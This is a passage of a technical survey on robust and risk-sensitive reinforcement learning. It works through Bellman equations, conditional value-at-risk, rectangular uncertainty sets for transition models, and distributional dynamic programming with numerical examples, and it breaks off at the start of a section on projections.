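# Robust reinforcement learning under distribution shift and risk constraints: distributional dynamic programming and robust batch learning

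## Decision processes, tail risk and what can change at deployment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The program learns a policy, a rule that selects an action in each situation. Most methods look for the policy with the highest average reward in the training environment, but such a policy can fail in two ways. First, it may be deployed in an environment that differs from the training one. Robots are the usual example. Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe the "sim-to-real gap", the loss of performance when a policy moves from a simulator to a physical machine whose behaviour the simulator only approximates. Second, even in the expected environment, a policy with a high average reward may still lead to rare disasters.

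Robust methods address the first failure, and risk-sensitive methods address the second. They share much of their mathematics because the mean of the worst outcomes under one model equals the lowest mean over a family of altered models.

### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

These methods use the Markov decision process (MDP) as their common model. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r, a discount factor γ and a transition kernel P, which gives the probability P(s′|s,a) of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a. For a shop that manages its stock, the state is the number of items on the shelf, the action is the size of today's order, the kernel reflects customer demand, and the reward is the day's sales minus the costs of storage and empty shelves. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes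 next depend only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from one run of the process, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the return is finite however long the process runs. A γ below 1 also gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. The return is random because the transitions are random. The value function V(s) is the mean return when the process starts in state s and the agent follows the policy.

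One could estimate V by averaging many simulated runs. Dynamic programming takes a shorter route. The return from today is today's reward plus γ times the return from tomorrow, so the value of a state depends only on the immediate rewards and on the values of the states that can follow it. This relation is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

Applying the right-hand side to any guess at V produces a new guess. This update is called the Bellman operator, and repeating it leads to the true values from any starting point. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in any state. The update averages each guess over the next states, which cannot increase the largest difference, and multiplies the result by γ. The rewards are the same for both guesses, so they cancel. The guesses therefore differ by at most γd after one update and γᵏd after k updates. An operator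 with this property is called a γ-contraction and has exactly one fixed point, a guess that the update leaves unchanged. As Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) recall in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, that fixed point is the value function.

The discount factor γ determines how quickly the updates converge. If a process gives a reward of 1 at every step and γ is 0.9, its value is 10. Starting from a guess of 0, the updates give 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, and come within 1% of the value after 44 updates. At γ = 0.99, the same accuracy takes 459 updates.

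To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, a planner replaces the average over actions with a maximum. The resulting operator is also a γ-contraction, and choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives an optimal policy. Many algorithms store a value Q(s,a) for each state and action, which is the mean return after taking a in s and following the policy from then on. Achab and Neu (2021), in *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming*, report that one round of standard value iteration takes on the order of |S|²|A| operations for |S| states and |A| actions, which is a baseline for the computation that more cautious methods require. All of this assumes that the kernel is known; otherwise, the learner has only sampled trajectories to work from.

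### What can change after training

A policy computed in this way is optimal for one kernel and one reward function, and deployment can upset either, along with several things that the Bellman equation leaves out. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort the possibilities by breaking one step of interaction into factors. If o stands for what the agent observes, the probability of a step is

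p(s,o,a,s′,r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s,o) · p(s′|s,a) · p(r|s,a,s′)

Each factor can change while the others stay fixed. At the start of an episode, p(s) is the distribution of starting states. A worn or noisy sensor changes p(o|s). Running the same policy at lower numerical precision changes p(a|s,o) when it makes the policy select different actions. The transition kernel is p(s′|s,a), and a change in it is a dynamics shift. The last factor is the reward mechanism.

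On this account, a shift is a change in the rules that generate the data. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule keep producing new observations without any shift, but if they start moving two cells per step, the transition kernel has changed. A shift can also leave the distribution of observations unchanged. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, the agent starts on the left in 70% of episodes, and a camera correctly reports its side. Later it starts there in only 30% of episodes, but the camera image is now mirrored. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so it can't detect the shift until it moves.

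The sorting matters because protection against a change in one factor does not carry over to another. Wibowo and colleagues ran three standard learning algorithms in small grid worlds, changed individual components, and also compared published benchmark results. The ranking of methods depended on which component changed, and no method ranked first in every case. Calling a method "robust" is therefore uninformative without specifying the component and the size of the change. Most of the robust literature that Moos and colleagues survey concerns the transition kernel, with smaller groups of methods for outside forces, corrupted actions and corrupted observations.

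The length of use is not one of the five factors, since running a process for longer changes none of its rules, but it can affect whether a policy is optimal. *Robust Batch Policy Learning in Markov Decision Processes* (Qi and Liao, 2020) considers mobile health applications, where data from a pilot study are used to learn a policy that prompts people to exercise or rest. Other people then use the policy for an unknown length of time. The paper measures performance by the average reward over T steps from some distribution of starting states, and the best policy for one T and starting distribution may not be the best for another. For example, a policy that accepts early losses to reach good states does poorly over a week but very well over a year. Early rewards depend heavily on where the process began. Under suitable mixing conditions, the share of time spent in each state converges to the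 policy's stationary distribution, and the starting state stops mattering.

Training and deployment can also differ when the environment stays the same. In batch, or offline, learning, the learner has only a fixed set of trajectories recorded under an earlier policy, called the behaviour policy. To improve on the behaviour policy, a learned policy must act differently, so it visits different states, and the data may contain almost no information about them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows how quickly errors can accumulate as a result. Suppose that the data include the optimal action for every recorded state, and that a policy trained to imitate those actions errs with probability ε in states like those recorded. Over H steps, the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because a single error can lead to unfamiliar states,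 where the bound ε no longer applies and errors may continue to the end. If training could also use data from the states that the learned policy itself visits, the guarantee would grow only as Hε. For H = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the first guarantee allows 1,000 mistakes, or one at every step, and the second allows one in total.

Levine and colleagues call this distributional shift, while Wibowo and colleagues class it as poor data coverage because the rules generating the data have not changed. The second usage is more helpful here because the remedies differ. More varied data from the same environment would fix poor coverage, but no amount of data from the old kernel can show what a new kernel will be.

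### Bad luck and wrong models

Even when only the transition probabilities are uncertain, a low return can result from chance or from probabilities that differ from those assumed. Benyamine and colleagues use a two-state process that separates these explanations. The state Start gives a reward of 1 at each step. The process then stays in Start with probability x and otherwise moves permanently to End, which gives no reward. The value of Start is 1/(1 − γx). Suppose γ is 0.9 and x is known to be 0.5. The value is then 1.82, but half of all runs stop after one reward with a return of 1, while one run in 32 lasts for six or more rewards and returns at least 4.69. This spread is due to chance, and better knowledge of x would not reduce it.

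Suppose that x is unknown and could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The mean return could then lie anywhere between 1 and 10. This is uncertainty about the model, which data on x do reduce. Terms for the two kinds of uncertainty vary. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, distinguishes internal from parametric uncertainty, Moos and colleagues distinguish risk from ambiguity, and Benyamine and colleagues call uncertainty about the model epistemic.

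It also matters whether an error persists. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and one draw holds for the whole run, the mean return is 2.56, because a high x raises the return repeatedly. With a fresh draw at each step, the mean falls to 1.82, the same as for a fixed x of 0.5. Instead of averaging over models, a robust planner can take the lowest value over a set of kernels around a nominal model, which is the kernel estimated from data or taken from a simulator. If x can range from 0.4 to 0.6, that lowest value is 1.56.

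To say how far a kernel may stray from the nominal one, such methods need a measure of difference between two distributions p and q. Two are standard:

- Total variation distance, ½ Σ|p(i) − q(i)|, is the largest difference in probability that p and q give to any event, and lies between 0 and 1.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(i) log[p(i)/q(i)], is the mean under p of the log ratio of the two probabilities, and is infinite if p allows an outcome that q excludes.

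### The mean of the worst outcomes

The Bellman equation uses only expected returns, so variability due to chance must be measured separately. Achab and Neu point out that a guaranteed return of 0 and an equal chance of +1 or −1 have the same expected return, so an ordinary planner does not distinguish between them.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. More exactly, let F⁻¹(τ) be the quantile function of the return, the smallest outcome z for which the chance of a return of z or less is at least τ. Then

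CVaR at level α = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to α.

The integral splits the probability of an outcome that straddles the boundary. Achab and Neu illustrate this with four outcomes, −5, −1, 4 and 8, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. At α = 0.7, the worst 70% of the probability includes all of the −5 and −1 and half of the 4. Their contributions are −1, −0.4 and 0.4, which add up to −1, and dividing by 0.7 gives a CVaR of −1.43. The best 30% includes the other half of the 4 and all of the 8. It contributes 0.4 + 1.6 = 2, and its mean is 2/0.3 = 6.67. The contributions of the two parts add up to the ordinary mean of 1, and Achab and Neu's two-value method relies on this.

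CVaR falls to the worst outcome, −5, as α shrinks to 0.2, and approaches the mean as α rises towards 1. Value-at-risk, an older measure, is only the quantile at the boundary, here 4. If the worst outcome were −500 instead of −5, value-at-risk at this level would still be 4, but CVaR would drop from −1.43 to −142.86.

The name and conventions for CVaR vary across the literature. Benyamine and colleagues list average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk and superquantile as other names for it, and some authors call it expected shortfall. Some works also measure costs instead of rewards and number the level from the opposite end. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), for example, treats outcomes as costs and uses a tail of size 1 − α, so its level of 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 when outcomes are rewards.

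### Tail risk as a worst case over models

The link between risk and robustness is an identity. Let an adversary change the probabilities of the outcomes, on condition that they still add up to 1 and that none becomes more than 1/α times as large as before. The lowest mean that the adversary can reach is exactly CVaR at level α. For the four outcomes and α = 0.7, the cap is 1/0.7 = 1.43:

| Outcome | Original probability | Share in the worst 70% | Worst-case probability | Ratio of new to original |
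|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.286 | 1.43 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.571 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean under the new probabilities is −1.43 − 0.57 + 0.57 + 0 = −1.43, as before. No permitted reweighting gives a lower mean, because the two lowest outcomes already have probabilities at the cap and the next lowest has all the remaining probability. Any further transfer would have to move probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

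In a decision process, an outcome is a whole trajectory with its return. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the identity to trajectories, using an adversarial density to distort their distribution. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) accordingly interprets a CVaR objective as the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a given budget. If the policy and rewards stay the same and no trajectory becomes more than 1/α times as likely, the mean return at deployment is at least the CVaR computed beforehand. This holds whether the starting state or the kernel has changed. At α = 0.05, a trajectory can become up to 20 times as likely.

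The guarantee is also limited because reweighting cannot give positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the nominal model. Moving 0.01 of probability from the outcome 8 in the example to a new outcome of −1,000 produces a total variation distance of only 0.01, but it lowers the mean from 1 to −9.08, which is below the CVaR of the original distribution at every level. CVaR therefore does not protect against a disaster that the nominal model excludes, however small α is. Capping the ratios at 1/α does, however, keep the total variation distance at or below 1 − α. In the table, the distance is 0.26 and the limit is 0.3.

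### Coherent measures of risk

CVaR is one of many possible ways to reduce a distribution to a number, and some popular alternatives misbehave. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sound measure should have, and called a measure with all of them coherent. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, state them for a risk-adjusted value v, where higher is better:

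- monotonicity: if X is never below Y, then v(X) ≥ v(Y);
- translation invariance: a certain extra amount c raises the value by c;
- positive homogeneity: scaling all outcomes by a factor λ ≥ 0 scales the value by λ;
- superadditivity: v(X + Y) ≥ v(X) + v(Y), so that pooling two risks never makes matters worse than counting them separately.

The measure of risk in the 1999 paper is the negative of v, which reverses the last inequality and turns its name into subadditivity.

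Mean minus variance, an obvious candidate for a cautious objective, violates monotonicity. It assigns 0 to a certain payoff of 0 and 5 − 25 = −20 to an even chance of 0 or 10, although the gamble never pays less. Value-at-risk violates superadditivity. If two independent bets each lose 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise lose nothing, each has a value-at-risk of 0 at the 5% level, because its chance of loss is below 5%. Together they lose at least 100 with probability 0.078, so the pair has a value-at-risk of −100, below the sum of 0. CVaR at the same level is −80 for each bet and −103.2 for the pair, above the sum of −160.

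CVaR is coherent because it is the lowest mean over a set of distributions, and every such minimum is coherent. The minimum is superadditive because a single distribution has to be the worst case for X + Y, whereas X and Y taken separately may each have their own worst case. Artzner and colleagues also give the converse, that every coherent value is the lowest mean over some set of "test probabilities". The value is the ordinary mean if the set contains only the nominal distribution, and the single worst outcome if it contains every distribution on the possible outcomes. CVaR lies between these extremes, and its set contains the distributions whose density ratio to the nominal one is at most 1/α.

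## Planning against a set of possible transition models

Taking the lowest mean over a set of distributions gives a cautious value for a single gamble. A robust MDP extends this to a whole process by replacing the one transition kernel with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of kernels. The robust value of a policy is its lowest expected return over 𝒫, and the planner looks for the policy whose robust value is highest:

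max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

If the true kernel lies in 𝒫, the mean return at deployment is at least the robust value. This guarantee covers only the mean, so a single run can still have a low return by chance.

Work on such problems goes back to the 1970s (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*). The theory used today comes from *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui). Journal versions of both followed in 2005.

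### The robust Bellman update

A direct search would need the worst kernel for every policy. Both works avoid this by assuming that the adversary's choice of next-state distribution in one state and action places no limit on its choices elsewhere. The uncertainty set is then a product of separate sets 𝒫(s,a), one for each state and action, and has the name (s,a)-rectangular. Since today's choice by the adversary does not restrict tomorrow's, the planner can take the minimum one step at a time:

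V(s) ← maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

To update a state s, the planner starts with each action's nominal distribution over successor states and assigns each successor s′ the value r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′), using the current estimate of V. For each action, it then solves the inner problem of finding the distribution in 𝒫(s,a) that gives these values the lowest mean. The planner picks the action whose lowest mean is largest.

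This robust Bellman operator is still a γ-contraction. Suppose two guesses U and V differ by at most d in any state, and let p be the worst distribution for V at some state and action. Under p, the mean for U exceeds the mean for V by at most γd. The minimum for U is no higher than its mean under p, so it exceeds the minimum for V by at most γd. The same argument works with U and V exchanged. Iyengar proves that the operator's fixed point is the optimal robust value.

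Randomising between actions does not improve the worst case here. Each action has its own worst distribution, so the worst case of a mixture is the weighted average of the actions' worst cases, which cannot exceed the best of them. Iyengar shows that some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, even among policies that use the whole history. Ordinary MDPs can be formulated as linear programs, but the natural robust counterpart of this formulation is not a convex problem.

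### Reducing the inner problem to one number

The inner problem has as many unknowns as there are states, and the planner must solve it for every state and action in every round. For the usual sets, duality reduces it to a search over a single number. Write q for the nominal distribution, v(s′) for the number attached to successor s′, and ρ for the radius of the set. If 𝒫(s,a) contains every distribution within total variation distance ρ of q, then

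lowest mean = max over η of { E_q[min(v,η)] − ρ(η − v_min) }

where v_min is the lowest v of any state. Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) use an equivalent formula in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty*. The adversary's best move is to take probability ρ away from the best successors and put it on the worst state. The lowest mean is therefore 1 − ρ times the CVaR of v at level 1 − ρ, plus ρ times v_min. After sorting the states by v, a planner can find the best η by checking the sorted values in turn.

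For a set that contains every p with Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p log(p/q) of at most ρ, Iyengar derives

lowest mean = max over θ > 0 of { −θ log E_q[exp(−v/θ)] − θρ }

The worst distribution is proportional to q(s′)exp(−v(s′)/θ). It shifts weight smoothly towards low-value successor states, and more sharply when θ is small. Nilim and El Ghaoui solve the one-dimensional problem by bisection, halving an interval that contains the optimum until it is short enough. They conclude that robustness increases the computation needed for dynamic programming by only a logarithmic factor, or "practically no extra computing cost".

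Iyengar's timings are less favourable to robust value iteration. On random problems with 500 states and 10 actions, ordinary and robust value iteration both took about 150 rounds, but the robust version took about 8.8 seconds and the ordinary version 4.7. With 2,000 states, the robust version took 650 seconds and the ordinary version 136. These runs used a quadratic approximation to the Kullback–Leibler set and code that Iyengar describes as unoptimised.

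### The same two actions under different sets

A small example shows how much the shape of the set matters. Let γ be 0.9 and suppose both actions give a reward of 1. Action A leads to a state of value 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state of value 0 otherwise. Action B always leads to a state of value 8. No state has a value below 0. Under the nominal model, A is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 and B is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2.

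If the adversary can move up to 0.2 of the probability to any state, A's chance of reaching the state of value 10 drops to 0.7, so its mean successor value is 7 and the action is worth 7.3. For B, the adversary moves 0.2 of the probability to the state of value 0, although B never leads there under the nominal model. The mean successor value is then 6.4, and B is worth 6.76. If the adversary can use only successors that are already possible, A is still worth 7.3, but B has a single successor and stays at 8.2. This restriction changes the best action from A to B at the same radius.

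| Uncertainty set, radius 0.2 | Value of A | Value of B | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal model) | 9.1 | 8.2 | A |
| Total variation, any state | 7.3 | 6.76 | A |
| Total variation, nominal successors only | 7.3 | 8.2 | B |
| Kullback–Leibler, Σ p log(p/q) | 7.01 | 8.2 | B |
| Kullback–Leibler, Σ q log(q/p) | 6.59 | 6.89 | B |

The fourth row follows from the formula above with θ ≈ 6.7. No model in this set can include a new successor, because the model's divergence would be infinite. The last row reverses the two distributions in the divergence, as Nilim and El Ghaoui do in their "likelihood" sets. A model with a new successor can then have finite divergence, and up to 18% of B's probability can go to the state of value 0.

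Suppose the state of value 0 is a crash. The unrestricted total variation set allows a crash after any action, so the planner chooses an action with a known 10% chance of a crash over action B, which has none under the nominal model. This caution makes sense if the nominal model may have missed a way to crash after B. If physics rules out such a crash, the planner has chosen the riskier action to guard against an impossible event.

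### Tying the actions of one state together

An (s,a)-rectangular adversary can use its full radius on every action at once. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied the wider class of s-rectangular sets, where the adversary still chooses separately for each state but may face a joint limit on the actions within it. A typical limit is a budget κ on the sum of the deviations over those actions. Dynamic programming still works, and some optimal policy depends only on the current state, but there may be no deterministic optimal policy.

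The two actions above show why. Suppose the adversary can move a total of 0.2 of probability to any state, splitting that total between A and B as it likes. Always taking A gives the planner 7.3, as before, because the adversary uses the whole 0.2 on A. Always taking B gives 6.76. If the planner instead takes A with probability x, using the whole 0.2 on A lowers the mean successor value by 0.2 × 10 × x, and using it on B lowers it by 0.2 × 8 × (1 − x). At x = 4/9 both reductions are 0.89. The mixture's nominal mean successor value is 8.44, so its worst case is 7.56 and its robust value is 7.8, which is higher than that of either action alone.

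The gain depends on the adversary having to fix the distributions before the planner draws the action. Planning also requires more computation, because the planner must consider the actions together. Wiesemann and colleagues solve each update with a general-purpose optimisation solver, which suits only small problems. Ho and colleagues break the update into a few projection problems, each of which involves finding the smallest deviation from the nominal distribution that brings one action's mean down to a given level. Their method runs several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often takes only a logarithmic factor longer than solving an ordinary MDP.

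### When the adversary is too strong

Rectangular sets let the adversary combine choices that no single environment could produce. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or green, with between 15 and 45 of them blue. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A rectangular adversary may assume 15 blue balls at the first stage, which makes the chance of "not green" 45/90 = 0.5. It may then assume 45 blue balls at the second stage, which makes the chance of red among the balls that are not green 30/75 = 0.4. The worst-case chance of red is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, although the chance is 1/3 for every possible number of blue balls.

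Rectangularity also enlarges the uncertainty set when one unknown quantity, such as floor friction, affects many states. A rectangular adversary can choose high friction where the robot needs to slide and low friction where it needs to grip. The lower bound on the mean return remains valid, since the enlarged set still contains the true kernel, but the policy earns less reward because it is optimized against combinations that cannot occur.

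A rectangular adversary may also choose a different distribution at every visit to the same state, whereas in many applications the kernel is unknown but fixed. Iyengar proves that the two assumptions give the same robust value for a policy that always acts the same way in a given state, because the adversary's best response is to choose the same distribution every time. Nilim and El Ghaoui find the same equality for policies that depend on the state and the time. The equality does not extend to policies with memory, which can learn from past transitions and adapt to a fixed kernel. Iyengar notes that the best policy against a fixed kernel is generally not a fixed rule for each state. Robust dynamic programming does not account for the benefit of this learning.

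An adversary that chooses a new transition model at each visit to a state is a reasonable assumption when visits are far enough apart for conditions to change. Iyengar gives the example of a driver, who returns to the same junction after traffic has had time to change. The assumption fits a data network less well, because packets pass through the same node so quickly that delays hardly change between visits.

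### The price of leaving rectangularity

The obvious remedy is to restrict the set to plausible kernels and keep the links between states, but this makes planning hard. For general sets, even computing the robust value of one given policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds even with finitely many states and a set defined by linear inequalities. An optimal policy may also need both randomisation and memory.

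*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows that planning can be hard even with just two candidate kernels. It constructs finite-horizon problems in which finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. If the policy may randomise, the objective has strict local optima that are not global, so a method that improves the policy in small steps can get stuck. Making the set of kernels rectangular restores dynamic programming, but it also lets the adversary choose between the two kernels separately in each state, so a problem with 20 states has more than a million candidate kernels instead of two.

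Several proposals lie between these extremes. A "lightning does not strike twice" set caps the number of states whose parameters can deviate from the nominal model. If only the rewards are uncertain, optimal randomised policies are easy to compute for such sets, but Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) show that finding optimal deterministic ones is NP-hard. Factor models, also called r-rectangular models, build all the next-state distributions from a few shared factors, which the adversary chooses.

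In *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) looked for a necessary and sufficient condition for tractability and found that only s-rectangular models are tractable "in all generality". Factor models and related models are tractable only if the reward does not depend on the next state, and they are then equivalent to rectangular models. A planner who wants exact dynamic programming therefore has little choice but to accept some of the extra power that rectangularity gives the adversary.

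### Choosing the radius

When the nominal kernel is estimated from data, the radius ρ can be chosen to match a desired confidence level. Suppose a state–action pair occurs n times in the data, with observed successor frequencies q and true successor distribution p. For large n, 2n Σ p log(p/q) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with |S| − 1 degrees of freedom. Iyengar therefore sets ρ to 1/(2n) times the chi-squared quantile for the desired confidence level. At 95% confidence with three possible successors, the radius is 0.2 for 15 observations and 0.02 for 150. With 101 possible successors, a radius of 0.2 requires 311 observations.

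The approximation can fail badly with few observations. A successor with true probability 0.05 stays unseen in 15 trials with probability 0.46. Its observed frequency is then 0, so the divergence of the true distribution from the observed one is infinite, and no finite radius makes the set include the true distribution. The likelihood sets of Nilim and El Ghaoui avoid this because they allow unseen successors to have positive probability. The confidence level also applies to each state-action pair separately. If a planner estimates ten distributions independently and uses 95% sets, the probability that all ten sets contain their true distributions is only about 0.6.

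Both founding works warn against choosing sets for convenience. Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that separate intervals for each transition probability represent statistical error poorly and lead to very conservative policies. Iyengar advises against some other popular distance-based sets because there is no statistical basis for choosing their size. A total variation radius can be derived from a Kullback–Leibler radius. With natural logarithms, a Kullback–Leibler set of radius ρ lies inside the total variation set of radius √(ρ/2), so a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.2 gives a total variation radius of about 0.32. The total variation set keeps the coverage of the Kullback–Leibler set but adds new successor states, which makes the resulting policy more cautious.

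A shift in dynamics cannot be detected from data collected under the old transition kernel, so the radius of the uncertainty set must be based on knowledge of how far the environment can drift. Shazman and colleagues therefore allow the radius to come from either confidence intervals or domain knowledge.

Iyengar compared robust and ordinary policies on randomly generated stopping problems, in which the planner decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or continue. The problems had 100 or 200 states and used Kullback–Leibler sets. At 95% confidence, the robust policy lost about 15% of the nominal value, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy. The two policies differed in only a few states, which may explain why the loss was so small. Iyengar describes these experiments as preliminary, and results on random problems are weak evidence about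 any particular application.

### Continuous states

The methods so far store a value for every state, which is impossible when the state is, for example, the position and velocity of a drone. Ordinary reinforcement learning then fits a parameterised function to the values. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* why this can fail in the robust case. The robust update shrinks the largest error in any state, whereas fitting the function controls the average squared error. Alternating the two steps may reduce neither error, and the estimates can diverge even with linear functions. One earlier condition for convergence required that no kernel in the set make any next state more than 1/γ times as likely as the nominal model does, which allows an increase of about 1% at γ = 0.99.

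Li and colleagues instead restrict the set to mixtures of a finite number of complete kernels, for example those of a supply chain under low, normal and peak demand. The adversary chooses the mixture weights, which may differ from state to state, so the set is s-rectangular. Their method converges from any starting point, up to the error of the function class, without limits on γ or the size of the set. It does not protect against demand patterns that no mixture of the listed kernels reproduces.

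Another approach plans only for the current state. The algorithm of Shazman and colleagues uses a simulator to sample successors of each action, repeats this from each successor to a fixed depth, and then works back up the tree with the total variation formula. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the depth. The formula also needs v_min, the lowest value of any state, which is very hard to find in a continuous space. Shazman and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative and that there is an inescapable fail state with zero reward, which makes the lowest value 0. Under this assumption, every action at every step can lead straight to the fail state, which is the same feature that lowered B to 6.76. In tests on two benchmark problems with wrong dynamics, the robust planner had far fewer catastrophic failures and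 higher returns than the ordinary version.

### Long-run average reward

For a process that runs indefinitely, such as a server or a power grid, the average reward per step may be a better objective than a discounted sum. Without discounting, the contraction argument no longer applies. The robust equation becomes T(u) = u + g, where T is the robust update with γ = 1, g is the long-run average reward, and u(s) measures how much better or worse it is to start in s. A solution with a single g for all states exists only if the process cannot split into separate parts with different averages.

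*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) gives conditions that depend on the shape of the set. Under total variation, any positive radius is enough, because the adversary can send some probability to any state. A Kullback–Leibler adversary cannot add transitions but can remove them, which might leave some states unable to reach others. The conditions for this case therefore require a nominal model whose recurring states can all reach one another, and a radius small enough to keep every nominal transition. Removing a transition of probability 0.1 takes a divergence of at least −log 0.9, or about 0.105, so a radius of 0.2 would be too large for action A. Under these conditions, as in the discounted case, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. It can be deterministic for (s,a)-rectangular sets but may have to randomise for s-rectangular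 ones.

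## Computing the whole distribution of returns

Robust dynamic programming stores one mean per state, but the CVaR of a policy's return, or the chance that the return falls below some level, depends on the whole distribution. Simulation can estimate that distribution, but it takes many runs to capture the rare outcomes that matter most for risk. Dynamic programming is again more efficient. *Nonparametric Return Distribution Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2010) derived a Bellman equation for the distribution. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) analysed whether applying this equation repeatedly converges, and used it to train neural networks.

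### The distributional Bellman operator

Let Z(s,a) be the random return after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a fixed policy π. By the same recursion as for the mean, Z(s,a) has the same distribution as

r(s,a,s′) + γZ(s′,a′), with s′ drawn from P(·|s,a) and a′ from π(·|s′).

The distributional Bellman operator applies this expression to a guess at the return distributions. For each possible successor, it multiplies every value in the guessed distribution by γ and adds the reward. It then mixes the resulting distributions, weighting each by its successor's probability. Morimura and colleagues write the same update in terms of cumulative probabilities. The chance that the return is at most z is the average, over successors and rewards, of the chance that the return from the successor is at most (z − r)/γ.

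In the earlier example, the state Start gives a reward of 1, then repeats with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends. With γ = 0.9 and an initial guess that every return is 0, the first update gives Start a return of 1 with probability 1. The second gives 1 or 1.9 with equal probability. The third gives 1 with probability 0.5, and 1.9 and 2.71 with probability 0.25 each. The means of these distributions are 1, 1.45 and 1.65, as in ordinary dynamic programming, and they approach the true value of 1.82.

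To say that the distributions converge as well, one needs a distance between them. The p-Wasserstein distance compares quantile functions:

W_p(μ,ν) = ( ∫ |F_μ⁻¹(τ) − F_ν⁻¹(τ)|ᵖ dτ )^(1/p), with τ running from 0 to 1.

W₁ is the average gap between matching quantiles, and W_∞ is the largest gap. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the operator is a γ-contraction in the largest W_p over all states and actions. Adding the same reward to two distributions leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and scaling both by γ multiplies the gaps by γ. Mixing over successors cannot make the distance greater than the largest distance at any successor. Repeated updates therefore converge to the operator's fixed point, the true return distributions of the policy. Work on learning from samples, such as *Online Inference in Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026), still targets this fixed point.

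Whether the distributional Bellman operator is a contraction depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. Two deterministic returns of 10 and 10.1 have a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, which an update with γ = 0.9 reduces to 0.09. Their total variation distance stays at 1 because the two distributions never share an outcome. The operator is not a contraction in total variation or Kullback–Leibler divergence.

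### The growing number of atoms

An atom is a single value that carries positive probability. If every guess has N atoms, an update can produce N atoms for each successor state and action, so the number of atoms can grow by a factor of |S||A| each time. Achab and Neu call this "atomic fission". With two states, two actions and two initial atoms, ten updates can produce about 2.1 million atoms per state and action. The number grows more slowly in some processes, and Start gains only one atom per update, but a practical method cannot rely on slow growth.

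Morimura and colleagues limit memory by keeping K sample returns, or particles, for each state. After a transition with reward r, their algorithm replaces randomly chosen particles of the current state with r + γ times randomly chosen particles of the next state. If the other states' particles stay fixed, the largest gap between the resulting cumulative distribution and the exact update shrinks in proportion to 1/√K and averages at most about 0.027 for 1,000 particles. This result covers only a single update, and because the operator is not a contraction in that distance, it does not show that errors stay small over many updates. They left convergence to later work.

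Another option is to fit a distribution with a few parameters. Morimura and colleagues tried Gaussian and Laplace distributions in *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Such distributions can miss a separate cluster of bad outcomes, which more flexible approximations can represent.

### Three projections

Most later methods follow each update with a projection, which replaces the result with a nearby distribution that has a fixed number of atoms.

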